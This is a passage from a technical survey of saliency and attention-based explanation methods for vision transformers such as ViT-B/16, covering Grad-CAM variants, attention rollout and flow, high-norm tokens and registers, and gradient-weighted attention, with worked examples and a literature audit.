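Six places, twelve blocks and two gradients make 144 possible maps for one image and one class, before any choice about heads. Wall and colleagues put the number of plausible maps at "well over 100". They drew many of them for a photograph of a soft-coated wheaten terrier that ViT-B/16 had classified correctly. Some maps highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and a few looked almost like negatives of the expected map. Middle blocks often gave more convincing maps than the last block. The maps disagree, but one photograph isn't enough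 to determine which is right.

### Why the last block gives a blank map

People who know Grad-CAM from convolutional networks will probably try the output of the last block first, since it looks like the counterpart of the last convolutional layer. Call the tokens there $z_0, z_1, \dots, z_{196}$. ViT-B/16 normalizes the class token $z_0$ and applies a linear layer, so

$$S_c = b_c + w^c \cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_0), \qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial z_i} = 0 \quad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, 196$$

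The patch tokens do not appear in the formula for the logit, so their gradients are exactly zero. The channel weights are averages of those gradients, so they are also zero, and so is the whole map. Rescaling the map to the range 0 to 1 would then divide zero by zero.

The class token last takes information from the patches in the attention step of the final block. The patch-token outputs of that step and later ones cannot affect the logit, which explains all the zeros in the table.

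Using the class token's gradient avoids the blank map, but the result is arguably worse. The weights are no longer zero, so multiplying them by the final patch tokens produces a visible map. But replacing all 196 of those tokens with random numbers would change the map completely and leave the logit the same. The map shows which final patch tokens resemble something that would raise the score if it were in the class token. It may happen to outline the object, but it measures neither the score's sensitivity to those patch tokens nor their contribution to it.

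Chefer, Gur and Wolf encountered the zero gradients in 2021, when they needed a version of Grad-CAM to compare with their own method. According to Wall and colleagues, Chefer's team used the class token's attention in the last block and described this only as the best way they had found.

Short descriptions of the method often leave unclear which tokens it uses. Nishankar and colleagues, for example, define Grad-CAM for transformers using the "spatial token embeddings" of the final encoder block, weighted by their averaged gradients. Under this definition, the embeddings could be the tokens leaving the block, in which case the map for ViT-B/16 would be blank, or the normalized tokens at the start of the block, in which case it would not be blank.

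### What the gradient passes through one step earlier

The usual solution is to take the normalized tokens at the start of the last block. These are the last token vectors whose patch entries can still affect the logit. The popular software library *pytorch-grad-cam* uses the normalization before attention, and the segmentation method CLIP-ES uses the one in the last block specifically.

At this point the gradient is no longer as simple as in ResNet-50. Let $u_j$ be the normalized token of patch j. In head h, let $v^h_j$ be its value vector, $a^h_j$ the class token's attention weight on it, $q^h$ the class token's query, and $o^h$ the weighted average of values that the class token receives. If $g^h$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to $o^h$, then

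$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial u_j} = \sum_h a^h_j\left[\,W_V^{h\top} g^h + \frac{g^h\cdot(v^h_j - o^h)}{\sqrt{64}}\,W_K^{h\top} q^h\right]$$

where $W_V^h$ and $W_K^h$ are the matrices that turn a token into its value and its key. The first term covers changes in what the patch passes on. The second covers changes in how much attention the patch gets, which helps the class only if the patch has something better to offer than the average the class token already receives. Everything later in the network, including the MLP and two more normalizations, is inside $g^h$, so the formula describes only small changes around the current image.

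Both terms contain the attention weight $a^h_j$, so the gradient differs from patch to patch. Grad-CAM then averages it, which causes the same error as in the 2 × 2 example for convolutional networks. Suppose there is one head, the class token puts 0.9 of its attention on patch A and 0.1 on patch B, and either patch would add 2 to the logit if it had all the attention. The second term is then zero, because neither patch would add more or less than the average, and the contributions are 1.8 and 0.2. Grad-CAM averages the two attention weights to 0.5 and gives each patch a score of 1. The total is still right, but the map no longer shows that patch A contributed nine times as much as patch B. Multiplying each token by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, would give 1.8 and 0.2.

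A map from this point also misses whatever the class token collected in the first eleven blocks, because that information reaches the last block inside the class token, which has no cell on the grid. How much this matters depends on when the class token collects information. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared the size of what each residual connection carries forward with the size of what the block adds. In the first half of a ViT-B/16, the class token mostly passed through unchanged, and in the second half the blocks changed it much more. This suggests that the class token collects information over several blocks, while the map covers only the last one.

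Ghiasi and colleagues found that a vision transformer can still classify most images correctly when the class token interacts with the patches only in the last block. They cut the class token off from the patches in blocks 1 to 11 and, before block 12, inserted a fixed class token computed without any image. The network classified 78.61% of the ImageNet validation images correctly, down from 84.20%. This gives some support to the usual choice of tokens, but the intact network may well use the earlier connections that the experiment cut.

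### Transformers that average their patch tokens

Some vision transformers have no class token and average their patch tokens instead, as Swin does. If the network normalizes each token and then averages, the pooling identity behind CAM holds again:

$$S_c = b_c + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w^c\cdot \mathrm{LN}(z_i)$$

Here N is the number of tokens, 49 for Swin's final grid. As in ResNet-50, the gradient is the same at every position, so CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree and, before the ReLU, split the logit exactly.

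This works only for the tokens after the final normalization. Doubling a token does not change its normalized version, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, so the dot product of a token before the normalization and its gradient is zero. HiResCAM would therefore give a blank map one step earlier, while Grad-CAM would give a different map, because it multiplies each token by the average gradient of all the tokens. If a network averages first and normalizes afterwards, the gradient is the same at every position, but the scores before the ReLU add up to zero, whatever the logit is.

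As in convolutional networks, the exact split applies to the final grid, not to the input pixels. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026) built this split into *SAP-ViT*, a classifier for medical images. They weight each final patch token $z_i$ by a learned number $\alpha_i$ and apply a linear layer to the sum, so patch i contributes exactly $\alpha_i\, w^c\cdot z_i$ to the logit. But they warn that the position of an influential token does not necessarily identify the part of the image responsible for it, because attention has mixed the tokens.

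Their remedy is a second network that estimates what each influential token contains beyond its own patch and then looks for input patches similar to that estimate. Zhang and colleagues call the result approximate. It warrants caution because part of the training pulls the estimate towards the token's own patch, which works against the aim of finding other sources. Two patches of healthy tissue can also look alike even if only one of them affected the token, so similarity does not establish influence.

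### Does a deep token still stand for its patch?

A token can still be matched to its patch even when most of its content comes from elsewhere. The clearest measurements of this come from BERT, a twelve-layer language model. In *On Identifiability in Transformers*, Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) computed how strongly each token in each layer responds to small changes in every input word. A token's own word accounted for a median of 30.6% of the total response after the first layer and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, 30% of the tokens responded more to some other word than to their own. Yet a linear map, followed by a search for the nearest input word in the sentence, matched 93% of the final tokens to the right word.

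Brunner and colleagues call these shares contributions, but the shares are based on gradients and so measure sensitivity. The sentences averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would be under 2%, and 10.7% is still a lot for one word. Reading a token as its own word therefore has some basis, but it leaves out most of what the token responds to. Images could differ because neighbouring patches often show much the same thing.

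For images, the evidence conflicts. Raghu and colleagues tested whether pairs of photographs with similar representations at a given token also look alike at a given patch of the input. In the final block of a transformer with a class token, tokens from the image's interior matched their own patch best, and more sharply than the cells of a ResNet did. The match was much weaker when they trained the same kind of transformer with average pooling. A classifier trained on a single final token of the pooled network did about as well as one trained on all the tokens, which suggests that the tokens held similar information about the whole image.

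Average pooling restores the exact split of the logit for Grad-CAM, but it also seems to weaken the link between a token and its patch. With a class token, the link looks stronger, but the final patch tokens have no effect on the prediction. Average pooling may weaken the link because training with it pushes every final token to support the right class, and a token from an empty patch of sky can do that only by copying information from other tokens.

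Ghiasi and colleagues disagree about the networks with a class token. They took the linear layer that ViT-B/16 had learned for its class token and applied it, without retraining, to single patch tokens from the last block. It classified images correctly 75.75% of the time on average, and 80.16% at the best position. They conclude that tokens stay local until the last block, which mixes them all in a kind of learned average pooling. Raghu and colleagues found that the patch tokens of their class-token network did poorly at classification. The two groups used different trained networks and tests, so both results may be correct.

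If Ghiasi and colleagues are right, the usual choice of normalized tokens at the start of the last block has an advantage, because those tokens still correspond to their patches. The tokens leaving the block would be nearly interchangeable, so rescaling a map made from them would stretch small differences over the full range of colours.

Karjauv (2026) tested the question more directly in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* by hiding the object. Karjauv first applied the final linear layer to each cell of the last grid in five pretrained networks and checked whether any cell outside the object's box predicted the object's class. In Swin and in MaxViT, another transformer that averages its final grid, at least one cell did so in about 90% of the images. With the object covered, this fell to 36% and 38%, respectively. The background cells had mostly been responding to an object elsewhere in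 the image, so a CAM map that highlights them can correctly show what they predict and still mislead anyone who looks at the pixels beneath them.

The convolutional networks also did this, but less often. The figure for ResNet-50 fell only from 34.5% to 28.7%, while EfficientNet's fell from 55.3% to 24.6%, a relative drop nearly as large as Swin's. Karjauv attributes the pattern in the transformers to attention, probably rightly, but some convolutional networks clearly spread evidence across the grid as well.

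In large transformers trained without labels, some background patches can stop representing their part of the image. *Revisiting [CLS] and Patch Token Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2026) describes them as tokens that lose their local context when the network reuses them to store global information. In *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026), Ma, Garg and Lucey traced one cause in DINOv2-L, using 100 photographs. Around blocks 13 to 15, these patches put unusually high attention on the class token, up to 0.40 of their total. Their vectors grew sharply a few blocks later, and the class token then began to attend to them heavily.

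To test whether the first step caused the others, Ma and colleagues limited how much attention any patch could put on the class token. Lower limits produced shorter vectors, and blocking this attention completely cut their average length from 523 to 124. The share of the class token's attention going to these patches fell from 0.286 to 0.115. The researchers had chosen the patches for their extreme attention, so any disturbance might have caused some of this second drop. The steady shrinking of the vectors is harder to explain that way.

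These patches also make the choice of table matter more. Before the intervention, their vectors were over nine times as long as those of ordinary patches. A map based on the residual stream multiplies the weights by those vectors, so a few patches of empty background can dominate the map. Normalization removes most of the difference in length but does not restore the local information.

### What 175 papers reported

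With so many options, a paper needs to state which one it used. Wall and colleagues checked how often papers do. In April 2026 they searched Google Scholar for papers from 2021 onward that mentioned both Grad-CAM and vision transformers, and kept the roughly 550 available from the open archive of the main computer vision conferences, the NeurIPS proceedings, or the journal *IEEE Access*. They screened these by hand, added earlier work that the papers relied on, and read all 175 papers that had applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a transformer.

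| What the paper cited or explained | Papers |
|---|---|
| Only methods made for convolutional networks | 101 |
| A justification of its own, or earlier work on transformers that it followed | 26 |
| Earlier work on transformers, without saying that it used that method | 18 |
| Only the *pytorch-grad-cam* library | 17 |
| Nothing | 13 |

The 17 papers that cite the library specify their method somewhat better than the 13 that cite nothing, because the code contains a definite formula. But the user still chooses the layer, so the citation alone does not determine the map.

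Among the 26 papers in the second row, Wall and colleagues found 13 distinct adaptations. Six use token vectors. The other seven use attention matrices and usually multiply them by gradients without first averaging over positions. The most influential adaptation comes from ALBEF, a model that relates images to text, and was adopted by eight other papers. Nine of the 13 were not adopted by any other paper in the collection.

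Besides using different tables, the papers compute and apply gradients differently. Ming and colleagues (2024) multiply each feature by its own gradient and add up the channels, which is HiResCAM's formula under another name. Xue and colleagues (2025), who classify lung nodules, average the gradient over a token's entries, which gives one weight per patch instead of one per channel. The formula, as Wall and colleagues give it, then adds the weighted tokens together. That leaves one number per entry and no positions to draw, so the description must be missing a step. CLIP-ES differentiates the softmax probability instead of the logit, so the competing classes also affect the map. Even in this careful group of 13 papers, five do not say exactly which activations or attention maps they used.

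The audit has acknowledged limits. A keyword search misses papers, and coding an unclear description takes judgment. The audit also counts Swin as a vision transformer, but citing the original method is much less of a problem for Swin, which averages its grid, than for ViT-B/16. Most importantly, the audit measures how well papers describe their method, not whether the maps are faithful. Still, only a very large coding error would change the overall result.

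In 135 of the 175 papers, Grad-CAM only supplied pictures. In another 23, it was part of a larger system, such as one that uses the map to choose which patches to mask or where to start a segmentation. In those 23, an unclear description of Grad-CAM affects the system's output as well as the reader's impression of it.

An adaptation can arguably be useful without a proof. CLIP-ES uses its maps to help label the pixels of objects, and anyone can check those labels against hand-drawn outlines, whether or not the map explains the network. Wall and colleagues accept this, and they ask only that authors say what they did, without recommending one correct version. That standard seems fair for finding objects. A claim about why the network gave its answer needs more, because a fully specified map can still be wrong, as the class-token gradient at the last output shows.

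Their requirements come down to a short list:

- the block, and which table of numbers within it
- the score whose gradient the method takes, and whether that is before or after the softmax
- what happens to the class token and any other token without a position
- which gradients the method averages, and over what
- how it combines heads, and blocks if it uses more than one
- how it turns the token scores into a grid and enlarges it

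All of this fits in a sentence or two. For the common version, a paper could say: "We used the normalized tokens before attention in block 12 of ViT-B/16, weighted by the gradient of the predicted class's logit averaged over the 196 patch tokens. We dropped the class token, applied a ReLU, arranged the scores row by row in a 14 × 14 grid and enlarged it bilinearly." A reader could then reproduce the map and work out that it leaves out all the information added to the class token before block 12.

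## Raw attention and attention rollout

An attention map requires no gradient and no choice of feature maps, because each head already gives every patch a positive weight. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) expresses a common view when it calls vision transformers "self-explaining", on the grounds that the weights quantify what each token contributes to the prediction. That is a strong claim, since the network uses these weights to average vectors.

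### Three maps from one set of weights

The simplest map, usually called raw attention, takes the class token's row from each head's attention matrix in the last layer and averages the rows. In ViT-B/16, patch j gets the score

$$m_j = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h=1}^{12} A^{(12,h)}_{0j}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 196$$

where index 0 is the class token. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, define their attention maps this way. The weight that the class token puts on itself has no place on the grid, so the map leaves it out.

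Raw attention ignores the first eleven layers, in which the tokens have already exchanged information. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Attention rollout treats each weight as the share of a token's content that came from another token. To represent the residual connection, they add the identity matrix to the head-averaged attention matrix and halve the sum, which makes each row add up to 1 again. Rollout is the product over all layers:

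$$\tilde A^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I + A^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad R = \tilde A^{(12)}\,\tilde A^{(11)}\cdots \tilde A^{(1)}$$

The map is the class token's row of R without its first entry. Each remaining entry sums the contributions of all paths from one patch to the class token, where a path's contribution is the product of the weights along it.

A network with two layers, one head and three tokens (class, a, b) is enough to see the difference. Let its attention matrices be

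$$A^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.4 & 0.4 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{(2)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

In layer 2 the class token puts all its weight on a, so raw attention gives b nothing. But b had two ways to reach the class token. The class token attended to b directly in layer 1, and so did a, which the class token then attended to in layer 2. Rollout counts both:

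$$0.5\,(0.6,\ 0.2,\ 0.2) + 0.5\,(0,\ 0.75,\ 0.25) = (0.3,\ 0.475,\ 0.225)$$

Of b's 0.225, 0.1 came directly and 0.125 came through a.

Attention flow, the other proposal, uses the same weights (including the residual halves) as the capacities of connections in a network. A patch's score is the largest flow the network can carry between it and the class token, so each path is limited by its smallest capacity. For b, this gives 0.2 directly and 0.25 through a. Abnar and Zuidema compute each token's maximum separately, so several tokens can use the same connection and the scores need not add up to 1.

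| Map | Class token | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Attention rollout | 0.3 | 0.475 | 0.225 |
| Attention flow | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.45 |

With d layers and n tokens, the computation for attention flow grows as d²n⁴, compared with dn² for rollout. For ViT-B/16, the first expression is about 466,000 times the second. Chefer, Gur and Wolf left flow out of their vision experiments in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) because it was too slow.

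The original evidence for both methods comes from text. Abnar and Zuidema trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. For the last layer, the rank correlation between these changes and the attention scores averaged 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. This large improvement did not carry over to a pretrained language model that classified film reviews by sentiment, where the correlations with input gradients were 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the methods rest on "many simplifying assumptions".

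### What the weights leave out

One of those assumptions is that a large weight means a large contribution. An attention head outputs a sum of value vectors multiplied by their weights, but the maps use only the weights. Suppose that a's value vector in layer 2 of the example is zero. The weights and all three maps stay the same, because the weights depend on queries and keys. The class token now receives nothing in layer 2, so all its information from the patches comes from layer 1, where a and b have equal weights. However, raw attention still assigns all the credit to a, and rollout assigns a more than twice as much as b.

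Something close to this happens in trained language models. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the output of a head for token i as

$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O$$

and measured the length of each term, $\|\alpha_{ij} f(x_j)\|$, instead of the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ alone. In BERT, the separator token that marks the end of a passage gets very large weights. Its transformed vectors tend to be short where its weights are large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so it contributes little. For ordinary words the correlation was only −0.06. The pattern suggests that a head can use the separator as a place to put its attention when it has nothing useful to collect, since a softmax forces the weights to add up to 1.

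Measuring vector lengths fixes the zero-value example, but length doesn't fully measure importance because it ignores direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector can point in a direction that has no effect on the logit of the class in question.

Rollout also assumes that the residual connection and the attention output matter equally in every layer. These equal weights come from adding two matrices and rescaling, not from measurement. Raghu and colleagues found that the class token in a ViT-B/16 passed through the early blocks almost unchanged and changed much more in the later ones, which is hard to reconcile with one fixed ratio. Some networks even learn the ratio. Rola (2026), in *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout*, points out that DINOv2, a family of vision transformers trained without labels, multiplies each channel of the attention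 output by a learned number before adding it. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) extends the length-based analysis to measure the split for each token.

Rollout assumes that half of each token comes through the residual connection at each layer, and this has large effects over many layers. Under this assumption, residual connections preserve only 1/4,096 of a token's original content after twelve layers, though the token's attention to itself can add to that share. In BERT, which also has twelve layers, Brunner and colleagues found that a token's own word still accounted for a median of 10.7% of its response to small input changes. The two numbers measure different things, but the gap suggests that rollout may mix tokens far more than the network does.

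Too much mixing eventually makes the map uninformative about the class token. Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, describe this with the Dobrushin coefficient, which for a matrix whose rows each add up to 1 is half the largest total difference between any two rows:

$$\kappa(R) = \frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j |R_{ij} - R_{kj}|$$

If κ is 0, all rows are the same. Biccari and colleagues show that the total difference between any row and the average row is less than 2κ. So when κ is small, the class token's map is nearly the same as the map for any patch, even a background patch. In their transformers, which predict a person's age from blood and clinical measurements, κ fell with depth. They state explicitly that they use rollout to study how attention spreads, not as a faithful attribution.

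Similar rows in rollout do not mean that the network's tokens have become similar. Rola gives a two-token example in which each token puts all its attention on the other. Averaging with the identity gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}\right] = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

so rollout can no longer tell the tokens apart after one layer. In a real layer they would become $x_1 + Wx_2$ and $x_2 + Wx_1$, where W combines the value and output matrices, and these are generally different vectors.

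Averaging the heads also ignores how much each one contributes to the output. If one head puts 0.9 of its weight on a and 0.1 on b, and another does the opposite, the average is an even split. But if the second head's output matrix is close to zero, nearly everything the class token receives comes from the first head, and most of that comes from a. Multiplying averaged matrices also gives equal weight to every sequence of heads through the layers, and ViT-B/16 has 12¹² of them, almost nine trillion. Abnar and Zuidema averaged the heads "for simplicity" and described how to analyse them separately.

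In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) partly defend rollout. They concede that the network never computes rollout's averages and products, but argue that rollout uses the matrices that move information between patches, so it should suit a transformer with global attention better than a method designed around convolutional feature maps. That prediction is reasonable to test, but using the right matrices does not mean that rollout combines them correctly.

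Rollout also leaves out the MLPs and normalization, usually on the grounds that they work on one token at a time and so can't carry information from one patch to another. But they can change how much that information matters. If b's content reaches the class token and the next MLP's output cancels it, b has no further effect on the answer through that route, but its rollout score doesn't change.

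Neither raw attention nor rollout depends on which class is being explained. Neither formula uses the 1,000 sets of class weights, which come after the last attention layer. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, each method gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat". The scores are also never negative, so evidence against a class can look the same as evidence for it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) therefore compares these two methods separately from class-specific ones, and it describes rollout as "empirically motivated and not theoretically justified". Later methods use gradients to make the explanation depend on the class.

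### The dispute over attention as explanation

Researchers working on text had argued about much of this before vision transformers existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied networks in which a bidirectional recurrent layer produces one vector per word and a single attention layer combines these vectors. They reasoned that attention weights that explain a prediction should agree with other measures of importance, and that very different weights should change the prediction.

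Jain and Wallace found that attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of word importance. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37 with gradients and about 0.3 with the effect of removing each word. They then kept the rest of the trained network fixed and searched for alternative attention weights. In one negative review, they could move the emphasis from "waste" to "was" while the output stayed at 0.01, a confidently negative prediction. The two sets of weights emphasize different words for the same output, so they can't both identify the main reason for it.

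Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search was too easy. Film reviews in the dataset average 179 words and the output is a single number, so many sets of weights will produce the same number. The trained network computes its weights with parameters learned jointly with the rest of the model, whereas Jain and Wallace chose new weights freely for each review. Finding a second explanation also doesn't make the first one false.

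They proposed stricter tests. In one, they trained the same network with equal weights on every word to check whether attention mattered at all. On a news dataset, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the attention weights there could explain little about the network's predictions. For predicting diabetes from hospital notes, it fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

Another test was to train a complete second network to copy the first one's predictions while using different attention. This worked, though the weights could not differ as wildly as in Jain and Wallace's search. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave each network's weights to a simpler classifier that processed every word without its context. On film reviews it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the second network's weights. The original weights had clearly picked out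 useful words. (In one of the two medical tasks, the two networks' weights worked equally well.)

The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation from a faithful one, and they accept that alternative attention weights are a problem for anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation". Their simpler classifier is good evidence that trained attention finds words useful for the task, but weaker evidence about how the original network used those words, since that network's recurrent layer had already mixed them. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and observed the effect on predictions. They took a middle position, concluding that attention "noisily predicts" importance and that ranking the weights by gradients often predicted their effects better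 than ranking them by size.

None of these experiments used a vision transformer, but one of Jain and Wallace's comparisons is still relevant to vision transformers. When they replaced the recurrent layer with one that handled each word separately, the correlation between attention and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65. Attention seems to be a much better guide to an input's importance when each vector still represents one input, whereas the tokens entering the last layer of ViT-B/16 have already been mixed by eleven earlier layers.

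Hu and colleagues found that a slight change to a photograph can move the attention map to the wrong region. This does not by itself show that the map is unfaithful, because a faithful map should move if the change also altered how the network reached its answer.

### Bright patches in empty background

A more visible defect in the attention maps of many vision transformers is a few very bright patches in places like plain sky or a blank wall. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) traced them to tokens with unusually long vectors, the kind that Ma and colleagues later studied. In the largest DINOv2 network, most patch tokens had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens appeared from around layer 15 of 40, mostly at patches that looked very similar to their neighbours.

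Darcet and colleagues trained simple linear models on individual tokens to test what information they contained. The models predicted a token's position in the image with 41.7% accuracy for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for high-norm ones. When the models had to identify the type of aircraft in a photograph from one randomly chosen token, accuracy was 17.1% for ordinary tokens and 79.1% for high-norm ones. These results were early evidence that the network reuses high-norm tokens to store global information.

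An attention map can therefore mislead about the image even when it correctly shows which tokens the class token attends to. For example, the class token may put a lot of weight on a token in the sky that no longer represents the sky. Because software scales a map to its brightest value, a few such tokens can also make the rest of the map nearly black.

Rollout does not necessarily remove high scores on background patches. If every token in every layer put half its attention on the same background patch, rollout over twelve layers would give that patch almost exactly half of every row, including the class token's. In real networks, tokens start attending heavily to such a patch only in later layers, so the earlier layers pass some of its score back to the patches from which its token collected information. How much they pass back depends on rollout's doubtful assumption that attention and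 the residual connection each contribute half.

As a remedy, Darcet and colleagues proposed adding a few extra tokens, called registers, which start as learned vectors, correspond to no part of the image and are discarded at the end. Networks trained with registers no longer produced high-norm patch tokens. One register was enough to clean up the maps visibly, though they used four. Accuracy on ImageNet did not suffer (for DINOv2 it rose from 84.3% to 84.8%), but the network has to be retrained from scratch.

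Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) avoided the retraining in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*. In a ViT-B/16 from OpenCLIP, which learns to match images with captions, the long vectors appeared right after the MLP in layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at those positions. The researchers added a blank token, copied the highest activations of such neurons to it, and set the neurons to zero at all other tokens. The long vector then formed in the blank token, and the class token's attention moved there too. Classification accuracy stayed the same. When they set the neurons to zero without moving the activations to a blank token, accuracy dropped by about 20%, so the network needs the long vectors, but they don't have to be in image patches.

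The experiment also undermines the justification for leaving out the MLPs, because an MLP determined where the class token would attend several layers later. Another test by Jiang and colleagues is even stronger evidence against raw attention. Writing a misleading word on an object can fool CLIP, the network that OpenCLIP reproduces, and in their test this worked 50.5% of the time. When they moved the high-norm tokens onto the patches with the writing, it worked only 7.5% of the time, about as rarely as when they painted over the writing. Because tokens moved in this way attract the class token's attention, a raw attention map would probably have been brightest at the patches whose content the network had just lost.

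Cleaner maps do not always outline objects better. Jiang and colleagues turned last-layer attention maps into outlines and compared them with hand-drawn ones, which tests localization but not faithfulness. With the added token, the average overlap rose from 34.7% to 40.0% for OpenCLIP, but only from 38.3% to 38.9% for DINOv2. A DINOv2 trained with registers scored 33.9%, lower than the original, although it labelled more pixels correctly.

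Baxevanakis and colleagues repeated the original register study on more networks and found that it had conflated bright patches in the attention map with high-norm tokens. The two usually coincide in the largest DINOv2, but the next size down had a dominant bright patch whose token did not have an unusually high norm, so checking norms is not enough to rule out a misleading attention map. They also found high-norm tokens in small versions of OpenCLIP and of DeiT3, which learns from labels, but not in small DINOv2 networks, so size alone can't be the cause. In Swin, the high-norm tokens formed clusters on meaningful regions instead of isolated dots.

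Registers cleaned the attention maps of the largest DINOv2 model. DINOv2 was the only family with published versions trained both with and without registers, so the study doesn't show how well they would work in other families.

Registers may also treat a symptom rather than the cause. In *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, Shi, Yu and Yang (2026) found the patch whose final token was most similar to the class token and checked whether it lay inside the object's bounding box. For a vision transformer trained on labels, it did in 42.7% of images without registers and 41.5% with them, compared with 68.4% for a ResNet (using its pooled average in place of the class token). Covering the half of the input patches most similar to the class token hardly affected accuracy and could even raise it slightly, but covering the least similar patches reduced it sharply.

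These numbers measure similarity to the class token, not attention directly. But they suggest that background tokens can carry information about the object, as Karjauv found in Swin, even when their vectors have a normal length.

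## Attention weighted by the gradient of a class

Attention rollout gives the same map for "dog" as for "cat" because its formula doesn't use the class weights. The gradient of a class's logit depends on those weights. If we treat each attention weight as an input to the rest of the network, we can use backpropagation to compute how fast the logit would change as that attention weight increased. These rates differ between classes, so weighting the attention by them gives a different map for each class.

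In the last layer the gradient has a simple form. Each head sends the class token a sum of value vectors $v_j$ multiplied by attention weights $a_j$. If $g$ is the gradient of the logit with respect to that sum, then

$$\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial a_j} = g\cdot v_j$$

Weighting attention by the gradient of a class score accounts for each patch's value vector and whether that vector raises the score, both of which raw attention leaves out. If a patch's value vector is zero, the gradient with respect to its attention weight is also zero, however much attention the patch receives.

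### The rule and a two-head example

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, built a map from these gradients. In each layer they multiply every head's attention matrix, entry by entry, by its gradient. They set negative products to zero, average the heads, and use the result to update a running matrix R, which starts as the identity:

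$$\bar A^{(\ell)} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\nabla A^{(\ell,h)}\odot A^{(\ell,h)}\right)^{+}, \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar A^{(\ell)} R$$

H is the number of heads, and the map is the class token's row of R without its first entry. Written out, R is the product of the matrices $I + \bar A^{(\ell)}$ from the last layer to the first. The rule is therefore attention rollout with different matrices and without the halving, and the identity again stands for the residual connection. (The same team's *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* used scores from relevance propagation where this rule uses attention weights.)

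Suppose an image has a cat patch and a dog patch, and a layer has two heads. The class token's attention to (cat, dog) is (0.6, 0.1) in head 1 and (0.1, 0.6) in head 2. Averaging the heads gives (0.35, 0.35), which doesn't separate the animals. Let the gradients of the "cat" logit be (2, 0) in head 1 and (0, −2) in head 2. The products are

$$(0.6,\ 0.1)\odot(2,\ 0) = (1.2,\ 0), \qquad (0.1,\ 0.6)\odot(0,\ -2) = (0,\ -1.2)$$

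and the rule turns them into (0.6, 0). If the gradients for "dog" have the opposite signs, its map is (0, 0.6).

The discarded −1.2 was evidence against "cat", but the dog patch gets the same score as a patch of blank wall. Because the rule drops negative products before it averages the heads, it can also give a positive score to a patch that had no net effect. For example, a patch with a product of 1.2 in one head and −1.2 in the other would score 0.6.

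Chefer and colleagues' ablations, in which they removed parts of the method one at a time, did not test this step. They did test the running sum, by making each layer's result replace R instead of being added to it. On DETR, a transformer that detects objects, they used the maps to outline the detected objects, and the change reduced average precision from 13.1 to 0.1. On LXMERT, which answers questions about pictures, the change made it irrelevant whether they removed the highest-scoring or the lowest-scoring words first. The running sum is therefore essential in both networks, though neither is a plain image classifier.

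### Where the formula parts from Grad-CAM

A common baseline is Grad-CAM with attention heads as channels. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, write it as a sum of the last layer's attention maps, each multiplied by its head's average gradient. For patch j, with N tokens and index 0 for the class token, the two formulas are

$$\text{Grad-CAM: } \sum_h \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \nabla A^{h}_{0i}\Big) A^{h}_{0j}, \qquad \text{Chefer and colleagues: } \frac{1}{H}\sum_h \big(\nabla A^{h}_{0j}\big)^{+} A^{h}_{0j}$$

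(The published baseline averages over the whole matrix, but in the last layer of a network like ViT-B/16 only the class token's row has nonzero gradients, so this changes only a constant factor.)

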